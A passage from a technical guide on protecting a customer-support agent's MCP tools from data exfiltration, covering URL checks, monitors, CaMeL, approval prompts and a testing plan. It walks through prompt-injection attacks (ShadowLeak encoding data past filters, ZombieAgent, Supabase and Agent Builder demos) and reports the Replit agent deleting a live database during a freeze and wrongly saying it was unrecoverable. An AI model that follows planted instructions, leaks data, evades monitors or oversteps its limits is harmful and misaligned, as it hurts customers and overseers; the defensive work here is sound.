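| one of eight prewritten queries | 3 | 18 |

A ten-character limit on search queries is too short for most useful searches, and the assistant could still leak a card number in two calls. Restricting the assistant to a list of prewritten queries is much safer. If the host also allows at most three searches, the assistant can reveal only about nine bits per session. The support company could use such a list for routine questions about courier delays, but not for open-ended research.

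A less restrictive check deletes every named entity, such as a person or company, from a query before the search. Gurung and colleagues applied this filter to the model they had trained to avoid leaks. The leak rate fell from 6.5% to 1.1%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 58.1% to 52.6%. Nobody was trying to get around the filter in that test. In ShadowLeak, the agent encoded the name and address before sending them, so a filter that looks for plain names would probably have missed both.

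### Opening only URLs that are already public

A platform can check where a URL came from instead of guessing what it contains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT does this with an OpenAI crawler that records public URLs and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens a URL on its own, ChatGPT looks for an exact match in the crawler's records. If it finds one, the agent may open the page. Otherwise, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

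A URL that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, whoever owns the site. OpenAI prefers checking for such URLs to keeping a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and an attacker could route a request through one of them. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, and people might get used to clicking through them.

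A harmless page that the crawler hasn't seen, perhaps because it is new, still leads to a detour or a warning. A company that builds its own host probably can't maintain an index of the public web, so it depends on a platform for this defence.

The main gap, noted at the start of this section, is that the choice of page can itself carry information. Radware's *ZombieAgent* used this to get around an earlier fix that let ChatGPT open URLs only exactly as it had received them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware reported the attack in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026.

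The check against public URLs makes the attack harder, since the attacker's pages must be in OpenAI's index, but it doesn't rule the attack out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the owner of a larger website probably has enough indexed pages already, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the weakness. With 32 pages to choose from, each visit carries five bits, so leaking a 16-digit number would take 11 visits.

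Embrace The Red suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session. Either would limit how much an attacker could learn from repeated visits, although a single visit could still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Some features may also lack the check. OpenAI introduced its first URL check in December 2023, but the author found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. Even where the check works, it covers only URLs, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a customer's address in a search query or a call to a connected server.

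### Using a second model as a monitor

OpenAI suggests that a developer who gives an agent both private data and web access have a second model read each outgoing call and block it if it seems to leak something. This can catch text that a fixed format would allow, but it requires an extra model call for each request.

In OpenAI's sample instructions, the monitor receives only the call, so it couldn't determine whether 14 Mill Lane is a shop or a customer's home. It also couldn't detect a fact split across several queries.

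Gurung and colleagues had a related difficulty when they needed a way to detect leaks during training without using much compute. A small model did poorly with only a prompt, so they trained it on 26,734 examples and also showed it the queries made so far and a list of the private facts. A company could give its monitor similar information, but the monitor would then hold private data too and would have to run somewhere the company trusts.

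Like the filters in the earlier tests, the monitor can miss an attack. For the support assistant, a monitor would make sense in addition to phasing, for example to detect when a worker has typed a customer's address into the public phase.

### Blocking outward tools after a private read

A host can also automate the switch Meta describes, in which an agent loses its outward tools when it starts using internal systems. In the support assistant, the first call to read_ticket, search_customers or read_customer would remove web_search for the rest of the session. The worker doesn't have to plan separate phases, but has to start a new session to search the web again.

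The rule works only if the host recognises private data from every source. A worker may paste a customer's email into the chat, or the assistant may recall private data from last week. The host has to treat both like a call to read_customer and keep web_search blocked while the text is in the context.

A finer rule would also consider who is meant to receive the data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which a company registers each private record with the people who may receive it. Code outside the model tracks which records the agent has read and checks the destination before the agent sends anything. The agent could then send a customer's record to that customer but not to a search provider. Paraphrasing the record wouldn't get around the rule, because the code doesn't rely on recognising the record's text.

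This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. It is difficult to use with language models mainly because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software must therefore assume every label on the input applies to all of the output. If the assistant reads 20 customers' records in one morning, everything it writes afterwards counts as containing data from all 20, so no customer may receive it. The support company can avoid most of this problem by starting a new session for each ticket.

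### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a single setting that closes many of the channels through which data can leave. It turns features off whether or not the model detects an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode in February for Enterprise, Edu and similar plans. In June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts. The table follows OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

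| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | only pages that OpenAI has cached |
| Images | ChatGPT can't retrieve them from the web and may not display them in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | no network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | off, but uploaded files still work |
| Apps on personal and self-managed Business accounts | no live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
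| Apps in workspaces with an administrator | whatever the administrator allows |

Cached pages prevent leaks because the request stays within OpenAI's network and never reaches an attacker's site. However, cached search results may be out of date or missing.

The mode turns off deep research, even though deep research can only read. OpenAI says it disables a feature completely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data will stay safe. This policy is hard to reconcile with its older argument that search and fetch calls hardly need human review because they are read-only.

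In workspaces with an administrator, the mode leaves a large gap because it doesn't automatically disable connected apps. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow any action by an untrusted app, including reads. It rates reads from trusted apps as a medium risk, since they are a poor way to send data out but can supply data worth stealing. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

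OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and originally aimed it at people such as executives and security teams. The support workers have a better reason than most to use it because they constantly handle strangers' messages and private addresses. An administrator could put them in a Lockdown Mode role and enable only the read tools on the company's own ticket and customer servers. Having only old search results would matter little when a worker summarises tickets, but it would prevent them from using search to check today's courier strikes.

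### CaMeL, the strictest form of data-flow rule

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, applies information-flow control inside a task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.

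If a worker asked about the effect of a courier strike on ticket 4127, the task might proceed like this:

1. The planning model writes a program that reads the ticket, finds the customer's record, extracts the town and searches the web for strikes there.
2. The interpreter reads the ticket. If it contains instructions to look up other customers, they have no effect, because the program has no such step.
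3. The quarantined model extracts the town from the record. An injection in the record could make it return the full address instead.
4. Before the web search, the interpreter sees that part of the query came from the customer database. If the company has a policy against sending such data to the search provider, the interpreter stops the call.

CaMeL therefore fixes the program in advance so that an injection can't add calls, but somebody still has to write a policy to keep private data out of the calls the program already contains. In this example, a strict policy would also block sending the town, which the worker might consider harmless.

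The interpreter labels each value separately, so using one customer's record doesn't restrict everything else in the task. This avoids much of the difficulty with labels that only accumulate.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an early summary of CaMeL, says it performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Later measurements found a much larger loss of performance. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with its authors' policies on 15 open models, most of them small, using the AgentDojo tasks. They also tested their own defence, CapLite. The table includes token use, which largely determines what a model costs to run.

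| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Leaks through a read-only fetch, out of 168 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 85 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 0 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 0 | 17,100 |

The fetch column covers attacks in which injected text told the agent to open an attacker's URL with a read-only tool. Undefended agents did so about half the time. CaMeL prevented all of these leaks but completed less than half as many harmless tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Small models often wrote programs that didn't run and retried after each failure. With one model, 68% of episodes ended without a working program.

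Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents that delegate work to each other and found that it reduced task success less for stronger models. On a set of industrial tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with injections, it cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. These experiments used no data-flow policies, so they measure only the effect of fixing the program in advance. Adding policies would probably also block some legitimate calls.

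Token use is also much higher with CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 1.6 times as many input tokens and about 35 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. The CaMeL runs allowed five attempts per task, so part of the increase may come from repeated attempts.

The attacks that still succeeded against Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, an agent read an injection in a database and included it in a summary for another agent. The receiving agent treated the injection as an instruction from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address, although each agent used CaMeL correctly. To fix this, the researchers sent instructions and outside data through separate channels. No attacks succeeded after this change,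 but it lowered the agents' success rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

CapLite avoids programs written by the model. It uses the tools' names and descriptions to decide which ones read and which ones write, and it lets the agent open a URL only if the user's request contains that URL. The URL rule explains the zero in the fetch column, but it also prevents the agent from following links it finds during its research. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of search queries. Xu and colleagues state that injected text can still change which lookups the agent performs, so an address could probably still reach the search provider.

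Other researchers have built on the same idea. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes Fides, which labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted text has influenced a sensitive argument. *SPA* (2026) keeps such labels from one request to the next, for agents that remember earlier work. It also labels decisions, so if a program opens one of two pages depending on whether a customer owes money, SPA treats the request for either page as containing private data. As long as the agent's labels are right, this closes the channel left open by OpenAI's check on public URLs.

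The support company can get much of CaMeL's benefit more simply by having a developer write and test the program for each routine task once. The ticket text then can't add steps, and no task fails because a model wrote a program that doesn't run. For the courier question, the program could take only the region from the customer's record, check it against a fixed list of regions and put it into a prewritten query. Even if an injection controlled that value, the search provider would receive nothing more specific than the name of a region.

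## Allowing write tools with human approval

An agent needs a write tool to answer a customer or correct an address, so the company can't remove the tool for those tasks. Instead, the company usually has a person approve each call.

### One call, one decision

Suppose a worker asks the assistant to correct the address of the customer who opened ticket 4127. The assistant finds the record, and the model writes a call to update_customer with the record's number and the new address. With approval on, the host holds this call and shows the worker the tool's name and arguments. The host forwards the call to the server only if the worker agrees; otherwise, the record stays as it was.

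When a tool call needs approval, OpenAI's API returns an approval request instead of a result. The developer's application is responsible for showing the call to a person, and it sends the decision back in a second request. Each approval covers only one call. The API can't verify who made the decision, so a developer could write an application that approves every request automatically, and the log would look much the same as if a person had read them all.

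OpenAI's default approval requirement for the API covers reads as well as writes. A developer could switch it off only for named tools, so that read_ticket runs without approval while update_customer always requires it.

OpenAI suggests that developers skip approvals once they trust a server, to reduce delay. But trust in the server is the wrong test for guarding against prompt injection, because a trusted server can still return a ticket in which a stranger has planted instructions to call a write tool.

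### Defaults in ChatGPT

ChatGPT asks less often than the API. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings.

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | nothing |
| Allow read actions | reads |
| Allow low-risk actions (the default) | whatever OpenAI's checks rate as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | every supported action |

By default, ChatGPT may ask about a higher-risk action or refuse it. This default applies unless an account, workspace, app or connection has its own policy.

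OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), dated June, says that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external write actions, and the developer guide to MCP servers says the same of every conversation. The help page is newer than both, so a company should assume that some writes now go through without a prompt. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message and editing a record, which would cover all three of the support assistant's write tools. But "may" does not guarantee review, and closing a ticket could count as low-risk because it is a small status change. To avoid relying on that classification, the company can choose "Allow read actions" and use a test ticket to check that ChatGPT asks before writing.

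A user can also approve future actions in advance. The card that ChatGPT shows before an action can include an option to allow future low-risk actions on the same account and, on some personal accounts, an option to always allow supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer the second option to members of managed workspaces. In developer mode, users can have ChatGPT remember a decision about one tool until they refresh the conversation or start a new one. The risk is that the worker has checked only the first call. If the worker approves a harmless reply and lets ChatGPT remember the choice, injected instructions in a ticket it reads later can cause it to send another reply without asking for approval.

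In developer mode, ChatGPT treats tools without a read-only label as write tools and by default asks before calling them.

Administrators decide which tools users can be asked to approve. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, they can turn individual read and write actions on or off for apps that support it, and set the workspace's default for approvals. On Enterprise and Edu plans, they can also restrict an app to certain roles.

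When an administrator enables both reads and writes for an app, by default ChatGPT also enables any actions the app adds later, according to the whitepaper. The app could therefore gain a write tool that nobody has reviewed, unless the administrator chooses to disable new actions. The approval settings cover ordinary conversations, but whoever builds a Workspace Agent, a separate kind of agent in ChatGPT, chooses when it asks for approval, within the workspace's policies.

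### A deleted database without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the programming platform Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), although nobody had planted any instructions for it to follow.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and had told it not to proceed without human approval. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But these instructions were only in the conversation. The software around the model didn't hold the destructive command for a human to approve or reject, so there was no approval step in the sense used here.

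Much of the coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had panicked. A model's explanation of its own mistake is itself generated text, and it can be wrong. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

A better explanation of the damage is that the application used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined this. A credential limited to a development copy would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model wrote. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development and live databases "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

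A real approval prompt would probably have worked during the freeze, because Lemkin expected no changes and any prompt to make one would have looked wrong. It's less clear that one would have worked on an ordinary day. A prompt shows the command but not necessarily what the command will affect, and a person who believes the database holds test data may well agree to empty it.

Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted it would enforce a code freeze.

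The support company can adopt part of this fix by developing its assistant on made-up customer records. In daily use, however, the assistant has to correct real addresses, so it needs some access to live data.

### Two demonstrations of injected writes

The write in the Replit case was a mistake. In two demonstrations from 2025, researchers caused the write on purpose.

The first, by a team at General Analysis, used Supabase, a database platform, and the code editor Cursor. A developer asked Cursor's agent to list recent support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. One ticket contained planted instructions, which led the agent to fetch private data from elsewhere in the database and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The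 agent also used a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that restrict which rows each user can read.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objected that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The row-level security rules were therefore in force but did not apply to the role the agent was using, so they did not protect the data.

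Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers to keep manual approval on and never connect agents to production data. Its read-only mode would also have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because the data left through a write. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

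An attentive developer could have stopped this attack at the approval prompt, because the developer had asked for a list, which doesn't require writing to the database. But Supabase warns that users tire of prompts and that an attacker may push part of a call off screen.

The second demonstration would have been harder to catch. PromptArmor built a sales workflow in Agent Builder, which assembles agents with little or no code, a week after OpenAI released the tool in October 2025. One agent read submissions from a web form, another fetched recent customer records from Salesforce, and a third emailed prospective customers. A planted form submission got the third agent to email customer records to the attacker.

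PromptArmor deliberately left human approval out of the workflow because it had seen companies build similar workflows without it, and because such workflows are meant to save people work. A guardrail step, in which a model checks the text for attacks, let the injection through. The agent that read the form sometimes identified an injection and did not act on it, but still passed the text unchanged to the next agent.

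With approval on, a salesperson would have seen an email to somebody who had just filled in the form, which is what the workflow is supposed to send. The tool and the recipient would both have looked normal, so the salesperson could have detected the attack only by reading the body of the message.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends approvals for every operation in such workflows, including reads. It also recommends passing only fixed fields from one step to the next. If the first agent could output only a company size and a product name chosen from lists, the attacker's sentences would never reach the agent that sends email. OpenAI adds that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

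### How a ticket reply carries data out

The support assistant's reply_to_ticket tool has the same weakness as the email tool. Suppose an attacker opens ticket 4127 and plants instructions in it. The assistant reads the ticket, looks up a different customer, and drafts a polite reply confirming delivery to that customer's address, 14 Mill Lane. The worker then has to decide whether to approve the call.

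The only fault in the call is that the reply includes somebody else's delivery address. An approver can't see this from the arguments, because they don't show where the assistant found the address. Support replies often include delivery addresses, and this reply goes to the person who asked. The tool also does what its description says and changes no customer record.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's confirmations flag potentially sensitive data. Here, many correct replies would include addresses, so workers would see the flag often and learn to ignore it.

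The host has forwarded every call in the session, so it can identify the records the assistant has read. It could make the prompt more useful by naming, above the reply, the two customers whose records the assistant opened, so the worker knows where to look. Without those names, the worker has to open the sender's record and compare it with the reply, which takes longer than most people will spend on a prompt.

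A leak through update_customer is just as hard to spot, because the worker sees a record number and an address, as they would for a genuine correction.

### How often people catch a bad call

The best figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which long asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%.

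A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the one for plans, the outlines that Claude Code submits before starting work. Users reject 39% of those. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference only suggests that they review commands carelessly.

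In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

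Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with its own automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and a support worker might take more care with real customers. On the other hand, a dangerous command is easier to recognise than the wrong address in a polite reply. The 13.6% figure probably doesn't carry over to other work, but the decline over a session is likely to. A support worker who approves one reply and one closure per ticket reaches 50 prompts after 25 tickets.

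People also get rid of approval prompts when they can. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. In a forum post, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, someone who uses ChatGPT to maintain a list of software tasks describes approving every update and asks for a way to allow them permanently. That request is reasonable for changes to a status field, and a company that refuses it everywhere will use up its workers' attention on calls that hardly matter.

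### Sandboxes and automated reviewers

One response to approval fatigue is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox suits an agent that writes and tests code, but the support assistant couldn't do its job in one because it has to work on a real ticket system and customer database.

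An automated reviewer is a closer substitute for a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks calls that could do real harm and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on 22 October.

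The reviewer misses some dangerous actions too.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped a request (earlier version) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (earlier version) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | 7% |

The reviewer did far better than people did on the testers' commands. It caught 937 and missed 116, of which the testers caught only six. Adding human approval to the reviewer would therefore have helped very little in that study.

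The 17% comes from a small sample, about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said permitted the action. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a worker's request to "deal with" ticket 4127.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they do in each.

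Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helps, because Anthropic's latest models fell for only 0.09% of attacks on average without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access in Codex and 5.83% when Codex's automated reviewer was on, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which might do better.

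Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not what the tools return, so text planted in a ticket can't reach it directly. But without those results it also can't trace a value to its source, so it couldn't check the address in a reply against a customer's record. It might still detect that the agent had looked up a second customer for no apparent reason.

Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and doesn't claim that auto mode replaces careful review. For the support company, it is sensible to let software handle the frequent, harmless calls and have people review only a few, so that they actually read them.

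### Making each write do less

The company can also limit what the write tools can do, so that a mistaken approval does less harm. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide tells developers of connected tools to validate every input on the server, even when the model supplied it, and to require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

ChatGPT can enforce some of these limits before a call leaves the platform. Enterprise administrators can use Parameter Constraints to restrict the values a tool accepts. For example, they could let an email tool send only to addresses at the company's own domain, or allow file sharing only with colleagues. The model receives the constraint in advance, so it can explain the limit to the user instead of making a call that fails.

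For the support assistant, the narrower tools might look like this.

| Original tool | Narrower version | Who approves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| reply_to_ticket | saves a draft that only staff can see | the worker, by sending it | the worker overlooks private data in the draft |
| close_ticket | closes only the ticket the session is about, and staff can reopen it | nobody | a ticket closes too early |
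| update_customer | changes one customer's address and keeps the old one | the worker, who sees both addresses | the new address is false |

Fixing the recipient works well for email but doesn't protect ticket replies, because their recipient is already fixed and may be the person who planted the injection. It is better for the assistant to write a draft that the worker opens in the ticket system, edits and sends, which is closer to writing a message than to dismissing a prompt. Drafts only help if workers read them, so the company might reduce their number by letting the assistant send the most routine messages from a short list of prewritten texts. These messages contain no free text, so they can't carry an address.

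Closing a ticket needs no approval as long as reopening it restores everything. If closing it also deletes attachments or starts a refund, the action is not reversible and this exemption no longer applies. An injected instruction could still use the ticket's open or closed status to signal a yes-or-no answer, but if each session is limited to one ticket, it can signal only one answer.

The original update_customer can change any field of any record. The narrower version accepts only a new address, and the server identifies the customer from the session the worker started, not from the model's input. Instructions injected into a ticket therefore can't change another customer's record. But if the assistant copies the address from the ticket, the worker can check only that the two addresses match, and a request from someone impersonating the customer would pass. The server could hold the change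 until the customer confirms it through the phone number or email address already on file.

If the company later adds a refund tool, it should cap both the amount of each refund and the total per day. With only a £50 cap per refund, instructions injected into a ticket could make the agent request £50 repeatedly, and a tired worker might approve every request.

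## Testing whether the limits hold

A limit can look right in the settings and still fail, for example because the access token has too many permissions or the agent has a second route to the same action. To find such gaps, the support company can list what the agent can reach, attempt every forbidden write, track marked false records, plant harmless instructions, and repeat the tests after each change.

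The company first needs a log of every request that leaves the host. A proxy or the servers should write it, because a model's account of its own actions can be wrong. The company also needs a few fake customers and tickets in the live systems, so that a failed test damages only those records.

### Listing everything the agent can reach

The tester sends a tools/list request to each server with the agent's own token, because an administrator's token could produce a different list. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to split a long list into pages, so the tester has to request every page. This part of the test passes if the log shows that the model received exactly the approved tools with their approved definitions.

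A tool allowlist doesn't cover the resources (such as files or database schemas) or prompts (prepared messages) that servers can also offer. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host decides how resources enter the context. If it includes them automatically, private data can reach the model without a tool call. Some resources are templates with a blank for something like a file path, so one entry may stand for a whole folder. Tools can also return links to resources that aren't on the server's resource list, so the tester has to check tool results for them. The test fails if the model's context contains a resource or prompt that nobody approved.

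Some routes don't involve MCP. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, the blogger bengreenberg retells a conference story about an employee whose agent had no email tool. The agent wrote a script and sent an email through Outlook with the employee's access. bengreenberg recommends starting from an action instead of the tool list, then writing down every route to it and whose identity each route presents to the service. If the support assistant's host also had a browser and could run code, the routes to changing a customer record might look like this.

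| Route | Identity the database sees | Does removing update_customer close it? |
|---|---|---|
| update_customer | the MCP server's role | yes |
| Browser signed in to the customer database | the worker | no |
| Code that the agent writes and runs | whichever account the code can use | no |
| Token left in the agent's environment | the token's owner | no |

The company can switch off the browser and code execution, or run them under an account that can't edit customer records.

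The inventory should cover all servers together, because tools from different servers can combine into the lethal trifecta. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) that could be used in such an attack. These figures are more than a year old, and they don't show how many users had connected a complete chain. The company can label each tool in its own assistant's inventory with the parts of the trifecta that the tool could supply.

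### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July 2026 revision of MCP added a route that testers could easily miss. A server that needs more information can now respond with questions when the host calls a tool, reads a resource or requests a prompt. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the host collects the answers and resends the original request with the answers in a separate field called inputResponses.

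Even a call to a read-only tool can lead to a request for private data. An outside ticket server could respond to a read_ticket call by requesting the customer's date of birth, and a log of tool arguments wouldn't contain the reply. Servers could already request such data before July, but they did it by initiating separate requests, which the new revision no longer supports.

A server may ask only for kinds of input that the host has declared it supports, so the company can block these requests by declaring none. Otherwise, the tester should check who answers them. The official Ruby client answers automatically once a developer has registered a handler, the code that supplies the answers (Model Context Protocol, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*). If that code doesn't ask the worker, nobody sees the question. The feature can also protect data, and in the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol,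 2026), Supabase welcomes it as a way to ask users to confirm a query that would delete data.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, which affects limits such as "only ticket 4127 during this session". A server can no longer use the connection to track which ticket the worker opened. It can instead issue a handle, a string that the model includes in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is a valid credential. That is true of servers without authentication, but for other servers, Model Context Protocol guidance is to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

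That check does not fully protect the support assistant. If a worker has two tickets open, both handles belong to that worker, and an injection could get the model to send the wrong one. Tying the ticket to the access token would be safer, because the model never handles the token. The tester should try one worker's handle with another worker's token, then the handle for ticket 4127 with a different ticket's number. The limit has failed if either call returns ticket text instead of an error.

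Caching needs a similar test. Servers now mark lists and resource contents as public or private to control whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy. If a server wrongly marks a customer record as public, a copy might reach a worker who isn't allowed to read it. The tester can read a resource with a broad token, request it again with a narrow one, and check that the second request fails.

Akamai, which sells security products, says the revision ends unsolicited prompts from servers and the hijacking of protocol sessions, but leaves developers to build the remaining security boundaries. Anthropic was still rolling out support for the revision across Claude products on release day, so a company may need to test hosts on both versions of the protocol.

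### Attempting each forbidden write

Next, the tester attempts every write that the company wants to prevent. The tester should send each call directly, at three points. If the tester only asked the assistant to make the call, the model might decline and the limit would remain untested.

| Where the tester sends the call | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| To the host's forwarding step, as if the model had written it | the host logs a refusal and the server logs nothing | the server receives the call |
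| To the MCP server, with the agent's real token | the server returns an error, such as code -32602 for an unknown tool | the server returns a normal result |
| To the database, with the credential the server uses | the database denies permission | the test record changes |

Testing only the first point would miss faults at the other two. If the host blocks update_customer, its log can't show whether the token would have allowed the change. If the server needs a credential that can write because other staff use the server, the third test will fail, and the company will know that it depends on only the host and the server to block changes.

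A call can fail for reasons other than the limit. The code -32602 also covers a missing resource and other invalid parameters, and a tool may reject a badly formatted date before it checks any permission. The tester should therefore first send the same call with a credential that is allowed to write, and confirm that the test record changes. The tester should then repeat the call with the agent's token and read the record again, because a faulty tool could change the data and then report an error.

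A company that uses a proxy should also test a request that names two different tools. Requests to remote servers now name the tool in a header as well as in the body, so a proxy can block tools without reading the body. The tester can send a request whose header names search_tickets and whose body names update_customer. The test passes if the request is refused, and the protocol reserves the code -32020 for this refusal. If the write goes through, neither the proxy nor the server compared the two names.

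If the company has kept a write tool but restricted it, the tester should try values just outside the limit. For update_customer, this means trying to change another customer's record, or a field other than the address.

### Following marked records

To find leaks, the tester gives each data source a false record containing a marker, a value that appears nowhere else. An invented customer might live on a street that doesn't exist, and an invented ticket might mention a made-up product. If the street name turns up in a search query, the tester knows the name came from the customer database.

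The assistant then carries out ordinary tasks with these records while the tester searches everything it sends. Tool arguments are only part of that.

| Where else to search | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| inputResponses | answers to a server's questions |
| Resource addresses | values that fill the blanks in a template |
| Updates to long-running tasks | further input for a job already in progress |
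| Direct web requests | addresses of pages, images and web-hosted resources |
| HTTP headers | copies of arguments that companies relaying the traffic can read |
| File transfers | the contents of a file |

File transfers may soon matter more because a draft extension, published by the Model Context Protocol project in November 2026, would send larger files straight to storage. The tool call would carry only details such as the file's type and size, so searching the call would miss a marker inside the file. The draft requires the host to get the user's approval before the transfer, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the transfer goes ahead.

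The assistant has to send a customer's name to the company's own database to find the record, so a marker in a request isn't necessarily a failure. The test passes if markers appear only in requests to services allowed to hold the record, and fails if one appears in a web_search query or in a reply to a different customer.

An exact search for the markers can miss a leak, because it won't find text that the agent encoded, as it did in ShadowLeak, or paraphrased. The tester can also search for parts of each marker and for common encodings, and read a sample of outgoing calls. Requests from a platform's own browser may not be in the company's log, so the tester has to get those records from the platform or keep the browser switched off.

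### Planting harmless instructions

The fourth step tests how the agent responds to instructions in text written by outsiders. The tester puts a harmless instruction in each source the model reads, requesting an action that is easy to find in the log, such as opening a page on the company's test site. The sources include tickets, fields that customers fill in, web pages, resources and the tool descriptions of a test server. They also include error messages, because Model Context Protocol guidance is to pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its call.

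Each task should run once with the planted instruction and once without it. If the agent makes a call only in the run with the instruction, the instruction probably caused it. Models vary between runs, so the tester should repeat the pair.

| What the log shows | What it means |
|---|---|
| The planted text never reached the model | the trial tested nothing |
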